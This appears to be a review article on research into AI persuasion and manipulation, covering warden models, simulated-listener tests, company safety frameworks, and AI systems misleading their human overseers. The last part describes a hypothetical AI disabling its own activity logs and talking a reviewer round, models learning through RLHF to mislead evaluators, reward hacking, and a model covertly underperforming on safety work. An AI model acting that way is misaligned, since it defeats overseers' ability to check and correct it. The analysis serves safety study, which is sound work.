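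In one choice between two real hotels, GPT-4o praised the one with the higher price and lower ratings. Half the people without protection chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. More of the warned group chose the better hotel, but they could have done so by simply rejecting whatever the chatbot praised. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only for suggestions that came with a tactic, so their measure can't distinguish discernment from distrust of the chatbot either.

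### A second AI that advises the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation and sends the user private advice when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and the user can ignore its advice. The trial included both misleading and honest assistants.

Each of the 120 participants made four imaginary decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and which files to let a coding assistant open. In two of them, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Half the participants had a warden.

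The warden, a model that watched the assistant, cut the success rate of assistants with a hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks, but by only 19 in hiring, where the drop was not statistically significant. The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant, so a protective model may not need to be as capable as the most capable persuader.

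Honest assistants also lost some influence, with people who had a warden making the choice the researchers considered right 8.6 percentage points less often. In hiring, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary comparison of candidates for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as suspicious and encouraged some people's existing caution. When the coding assistant had a good reason to ask for access to a folder, people with a warden often offered to upload particular files instead, which is arguably a sensible precaution.

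People became more discerning overall, since the warden reduced harmful influence about four times as much as helpful influence. Whether it would improve decisions in everyday use depends on how common manipulation is. If a share *p* of conversations is manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the warden's benefits and costs balance when

35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.20. In the trial, half the conversations were manipulative. If only one in a hundred were, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations and spoil about 85 good ones.

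But the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Giving a malicious program access to every personal file is much worse than making a legitimate one wait for an upload, so a warden could be worthwhile for decisions like that even if manipulation is rare. The estimate of 8.6 points is also rough, because it comes from a small sample and varied between tasks. A warden that raised fewer false alarms would be useful in many more conversations. It would still have to be trustworthy, because participants rated their trust in the tested warden at 3.9 out of 5, and Wachowiak and colleagues found that its advice changed people's decisions even when it was wrong.

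## Tests with simulated listeners and AI companies' safety evaluations

Testing a persuasive chatbot on people takes money, time and ethical approval, and companies release new models every few months. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the listener. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, ran a test covering 600 topics in about ten minutes per commercial model. They could also include requests that would be unethical to test on people, such as persuading someone to join a terrorist group.

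### Does the model try to persuade?

The Attempt to Persuade Eval has 100 topics in each of six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture and mass murder. A system prompt instructs the tested model to argue for a statement. GPT-4o plays a person whose agreement with the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each of three rounds, another model judges whether the tested model's message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

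The researchers assessed only what the persuader wrote, not whether the simulated listener changed its mind. The result therefore depends much less on how well a model imitates a human.

GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered helping with crimes better than persuading people to commit them.

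The labels are fairly reliable. They matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, on a sample with many hard cases. When other models served as the labeller or the listener, GPT-4o's rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%. The labelling models were poor at grading how strongly a message tried to persuade, so the test records only whether it tried.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, reported the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions of their models then made far fewer harmful attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of the most harmful requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost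 none.

Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of these requests when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to convince real people of a conspiracy theory when told to.

Other tests measure how a model persuades. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) introduces PersuSafety, which generates ethical and unethical persuasion tasks and simulates the conversations. It measures how often models refuse the unethical tasks and how often they use unethical strategies. Stronger models were generally better at achieving unethical goals. Models also used more unethical strategies when they stood to benefit or were under pressure to succeed.

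*DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns, a web design term for features that steer users against their own interests. Its creators acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their own views, and that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to be more manipulative.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval tests whether a model follows harmful instructions to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) points out that most research on AI persuasion also studies only models that were told to persuade. It examines whether models might persuade people without being told to, for instance after a developer has trained them to persuade for a harmless purpose.

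### How closely do simulated listeners resemble people?

To test whether persuasion would work, researchers need a much more realistic simulated listener. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how people's beliefs change during a conversation, then built a simulated listener to match those changes.

Their main comparison covers 171 people, who each had one conversation with GPT-5. Nine were controls who discussed something unrelated, and the other 162 were in three groups:

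- 32 people typed about a set topic, such as whether social media makes people stupid.
- 106 people typed about a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job.
- 24 people discussed a set topic aloud.

Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the other side. Opinions in all three groups moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side than in the control group, but the control group had only nine participants, so the comparison is weak.

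The researchers also asked people to rate the statement again after every message from the AI. They sorted 84 of these belief records by how the ratings changed over the conversation. In one group of 44 people, beliefs hardly moved (about 4 points on average). In the other group of 40, they moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The overall average of about 23 points describes few of these people well. The sorting method always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so finding two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Repeated questioning may also have made people's answers steadier.

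The simulated listener holds a small network of linked beliefs, each with a probability. The belief that short videos reduce attention span, for example, supports the belief that social media makes people stupid. Each message from the persuader goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It notes which belief each one bears on, which way it pushes, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
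2. A formula raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The change is larger if the argument is relevant and if its style suits the listener, since each simulated listener responds to one of the three styles.
3. A language model reads the new probabilities and the conversation so far, and writes the listener's reply.

In an ordinary simulation, one language model does all of this at once and outputs how convinced the listener is. The researchers compared their listener with one of this kind and with another whose prompt described the network.

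| Listener | How human it seemed (0–100) | Error in reproducing real people's beliefs, in points | Extra movement when the persuader only repeated its claim, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with formula | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 |
| Language model with network in prompt | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 | not tested |

The last column compares GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only wrote "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" on every turn. Repetition moved ordinary simulated listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved a listener from 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect.

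The repeating persuader ranked second out of six against one language-model listener and first against the other, ahead of most of the leading models, but last against the network. The choice of simulated listener can therefore change how models rank. A developer who trained a model on ordinary simulated listeners could reward techniques that would fail with people.

The case for the network itself is weaker. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave the scores for seeming human, so they reflect a model's output rather than human judgment. The researchers also never tested the repetition on people, though it seems unlikely that many would go from 3 to 92. On the most direct test, the error in reproducing the beliefs of 76 real people, the network was ahead by only about 0.2 points. Predicting each person's beliefs from those of other people with similar starting beliefs gave a slightly larger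 error. Moore and colleagues call this result a pilot signal.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a much larger scale in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that could harm or help the user. Four language models then read each transcript, along with the person's first rating of a related belief, and predicted the final rating.

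The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15–20% of the variation between people. The typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would have done almost as well. Adding people's age, personality and other details did not consistently improve the predictions.

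Even this task was easier than simulating a listener, which also requires generating the listener's replies. Here the models were given the real person's replies, and one such as "good point, I hadn't thought of that" is a strong clue that the person was persuaded.

Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text. The methods' scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of only 0.14. Simulated conversations are therefore useful for finding out what a model will write, but they are a poor way to measure whether the text persuades people.

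### How Google DeepMind decides on a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

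The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff and outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. The company treats the risk from a model below the critical level as acceptable. If a model reaches that level, developers must add protections and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must also approve the release.

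That body may consider what other companies offer. Under the framework, if a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, another such model probably adds little risk. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

Gemini 3 Pro went through this process in November 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company used simulated users to measure how often the model tried to manipulate, and 610 people in the UK to measure whether it succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to use them and when only asked to help the user decide. With real people, both models did better than printed arguments on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. The company concluded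 that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold and released it.

It makes sense to give the human study more weight, because simulated listeners predict people's reactions poorly. But the human study was small, with 421 people talking to a chatbot. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of one kind of belief change more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, with very wide margins of error. They conclude that the newer model was most likely more persuasive. If half of the participants had used each model, chance alone could move the gap between the models by about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no measure. The data are therefore weak evidence that persuasiveness increased, and even weaker evidence that it didn't.

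In March 2026, four months after the release, King announced nine larger experiments by Google DeepMind. They measured Gemini 3 Pro more precisely but did not compare it with the older model.

The company's outside testers also got a more reassuring result than FAR.AI did. They sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI directly ordered the model to persuade, which probably explains much of the difference. King explains that the manipulation research does not cover forbidden topics such as terrorism, which Google tests separately, so a model can stay below the manipulation level and still argue for causes such as terrorism when asked.

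The April 2026 version of the framework still calls the manipulation level exploratory. It adds a lower set of levels for significant but less than severe risks, and applies them to weapons and misaligned AI but not to manipulation. It classes manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to influence others. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would come under a different part of the framework, which covers models' ability to evade oversight.

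### Other companies and the European Union

Other developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in such a framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks, in its first Preparedness Framework, and ran simulated tests such as MakeMePay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money.

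In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures can limit what customers do, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had no formal threshold for persuasion, though they had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research.

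Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies whatever a company's own framework covers. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

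Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot that steers someone to a sponsored e-book has probably not broken the article, even if it hides its purpose, but one that talks people into ruinous investments might have.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that applies to the most capable models. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also lists harmful manipulation among four primary risks in a framework document linked to the code. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that standard and report the results to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, so they must assess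 manipulation even if their own frameworks set no threshold for it.

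## From persuading participants to manipulating human overseers

An overseer is a person who checks, approves or corrects an AI system's work, such as an engineer who reviews its code or an auditor who decides whether the system is safe to release. Some researchers worry that an AI system could acquire a goal its developers never intended and pursue it by influencing its overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in the introduction to their 2026 paper, where they mention AI systems swaying "the judgments of the humans tasked with auditing them".

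Suppose an AI system writes a change to a company's software that also turns off some of the records of the system's own activity. When the reviewer asks why, the system cites figures to argue that those records slow the program down and duplicate others, and the reviewer approves the change. The system had to change only one belief in one person, and the new belief had to last only until the reviewer approved the change.

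### How oversight differs from a persuasion experiment

None of the experiments described so far involved an AI system with a goal of its own or a person responsible for overseeing it.

| | Typical persuasion experiment | AI system and its overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Researchers, in the system prompt | Nobody intends it; it arises in training |
| Who the target is | A paid survey participant | Someone whose job is to find faults |
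| What belief is at stake | An opinion on a policy, candidate or theory | Whether a piece of work is correct or safe |
| How long contact lasts | About ten minutes, usually once | Months of regular work |
| Whether the target can check claims | Possible, but with little reason to | Often, using tests, records and colleagues |
| What detection costs the system | Nothing | Retraining, restrictions or shutdown |

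Most of these differences should make overseers harder to influence than participants, but longer contact could make them either harder or easier to influence. In the quiz experiment, people came to distrust a model that misled them often. If a system did honest work for months and then misled its overseer once, the overseer would have had no such warning and would already trust the system a good deal.

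Persuasion usually fades within months, but that protects an overseer only if someone reviews the decision again. These experiments usually measure persuasion in points on a rating scale, which can't be converted directly into approvals. Suppose reviewers approve a change only when they are at least 90% sure it is safe. An argument that adds 10 points of confidence changes no decisions if they start at 60%, but nearly all of them if they start at 85%.

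### The argument step by step

To get from "AI out-persuades expert debaters" to "AI could talk its overseers round", someone has to accept five premises:

1. AI systems are better at persuading people than skilled humans are.
2. Overseers are about as easy to persuade as the participants in these experiments.
3. Persuasion works on questions of correctness and safety as well as on opinions.
4. Overseers would not discover in time that the system's claims were false.
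5. A system with a goal of its own would try to persuade its overseers, and would get away with it often enough to matter.

The claim about AI's skill has the best support, at least for typed conversations between strangers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Changing sides resembles an overseer's decision more than a shift of a few points does.

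An AI system that is no more persuasive than a person could still mislead an overseer who hears only its explanation. How far the system can shift the overseer's view, and whether anyone argues the other side, matter more than whether it persuades better than people do.

### Experts as targets

Nobody tried to persuade the expert debaters. The researchers measured only the opinions of paid survey participants, so the contest provides no direct evidence on how easily specialists would change their minds about their own subject.

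AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which hints that knowledge may offer some protection. This compares AI with humans, so it doesn't prove that knowledgeable people moved less overall, and if knowledge does protect people, it doesn't seem to protect them much. However, an overseer may know far more about their work than even the best-informed participant knew about British policy.

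Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a weakness of human overseers called automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. They suggest that even highly trained evaluators may expect a system to be competent, because they assume nobody would pay them to evaluate an incompetent one.

### Checking an adviser that is usually right

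Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge a model they know is usually, but not always, right. Each of 192 Prolific participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5 freely. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

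Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking with the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting everything it said.

On the question that the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants ended with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies, so questioning the model clearly exposed its mistake for about one in five of the 192 participants. A newer model would probably contradict itself less often, giving people fewer of these clues.

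Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so part of the benefit may have come from trusting the model less overall. The researchers had not planned to compare the groups on the questions the model got wrong.

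In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research GPT-4's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. This casts some doubt on whether independent checks will protect overseers. But a web search is a fairly weak check, since people can easily find something that supports what they already believe. A reviewer who runs a program and sees it fail has much less room for interpretation.

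An AI adviser can also talk people out of correct beliefs about factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 after discussing them with an AI adviser that argued for one side. Among judges with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them. These judges were members of the public, however, not specialists.

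### Letting two AI systems argue

AI safety via debate (Irving et al., 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that the overseer, a human or a weaker model, hears both sides before judging which is right. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debating models could read but the judges could not. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21. Without help, these judges chose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time after hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% of the time after a debate.

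Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. AI judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when single advisers were. The researchers suggest that the advisers were already good at arguing for the truth, so the selection mainly improved their arguments for falsehoods. In a debate, both sides gained from the selection, but the side arguing for the truth gained more. The researchers did not test human judges with debaters of different strengths.

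These results depended on a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no way to tell.

Later results are less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions on little-known scientific and technological topics. The project involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main test, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people talked with a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

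The debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The advantage over a single adviser is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, chance could move the 9-point gap in final accuracy by about 15 points either way. Khan and colleagues' judges did much better, perhaps because they had verified quotations from a text that settled the question. Their weeks of practice may also have helped.

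Debaters may also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one AI debate each about a detective puzzle and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side relied on jargon, padded its case, committed logical fallacies or kept returning to its opening impression. This manipulative side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, but the evidence in the story stayed the same.

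The manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single style had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style, and those who did chose that side less often (48% compared with 63%). They may have been more careful readers to begin with.

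The average manipulative debate would probably have a smaller effect than these did. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. The experiment shows that a debate doesn't fully protect a judge against manipulation, but not that a debater would learn to manipulate by itself, because the researchers instructed the debaters to use these styles.

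Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% compared with 41%), but this may have little to do with speaking order. The truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder to solve.

### Learning to mislead from human feedback

An AI system could learn to manipulate people without planning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This reinforces whatever earns approval, including answers that only look right. If developers train on overseers' approvals, the training data will include the overseers' mistakes.

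Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on a stand-in for human approval, then asked people to check the models' answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each answer to a programming problem and could run their own tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted an answer on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

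| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted approval from judges of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Predicted approval from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained models invented more convincing statistics for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programming result is particularly relevant because the evaluators checked the work independently, but not thoroughly enough.

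Many later papers cited these results as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer, and the reward model's input left out the story entirely. The training therefore rewarded convincing answers, because it had almost no way to identify correct ones.

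Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but unlike in the original set-up, it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

The critique also appeared as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, with a reply from Wen's team. The team argued that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the story imitated human reviewers who have no time to read a long document. The argument about reviewers is reasonable, since overseers will often be short of time. The argument that such cuts are common is weaker, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to train a model on questions it cannot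 answer.

The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when training rewards a model for convincing a badly informed judge, but they don't show that well-run training has this effect. The critique affects the programming result less. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because there were only ten evaluators.

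Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from ratings by paid evaluators. Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that manipulation could emerge from training on user feedback, but their users were simulated, so the models may have learned tricks that would fail with real people. An overseer's job is also closer to a paid evaluator's than to a user's, because overseers and evaluators both have to judge whether the work is right, not only whether they like it.

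*Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines how this kind of training can strengthen a model's unwanted biases. In a survey, people tended to prefer the biased responses, as an AI evaluator did, and their favourite response matched the evaluator's 54% of the time. The survey measured preferences, so it is weak evidence that the responses misled anyone.

According to Carro and colleagues, other researchers have begun to train models through debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI as the judge. This training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Debate may therefore weaken the incentive to mislead without removing it.

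### Would a system try, and would anyone notice?

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, including those by Akbulut and colleagues, researchers gave the model its goal. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model had covertly underperformed on some safety work, which shows that the model hid what it was doing, but not that it persuaded anyone.

The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment had little effect, but it could try to persuade participants only when the subject came up. An overseer asks the system about its work directly, so the system could argue openly for its position and hide only its motive.

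It would still risk being caught. Experiment participants were poor at noticing false claims, but an overseer doesn't have to rely on a feeling that something is wrong. A single failed test can expose a false claim, however well the system argued for it. If each attempt has the same chance *c* of discovery, the chance of getting through *n* attempts is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ

If *c* were an illustrative 5%, a system would escape discovery 95% of the time if it tried once, but only about 36% of the time if it tried 20 times. Occasional checks are therefore a much better defence against habitual manipulation than against a single attempt at an important moment. The risk of discovery would deter only a system that took the consequences into account. A model that had picked up misleading habits from human feedback might keep misleading people anyway.

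Organisations can also have more than one person judge. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting groups of judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Suppose a system needs approval from three reviewers and has a 30% chance of persuading each one. Its chance of success is 0.3³, or 2.7%, if they judge independently, but could be close to 30% if all three read the same explanation and share the same blind spot.
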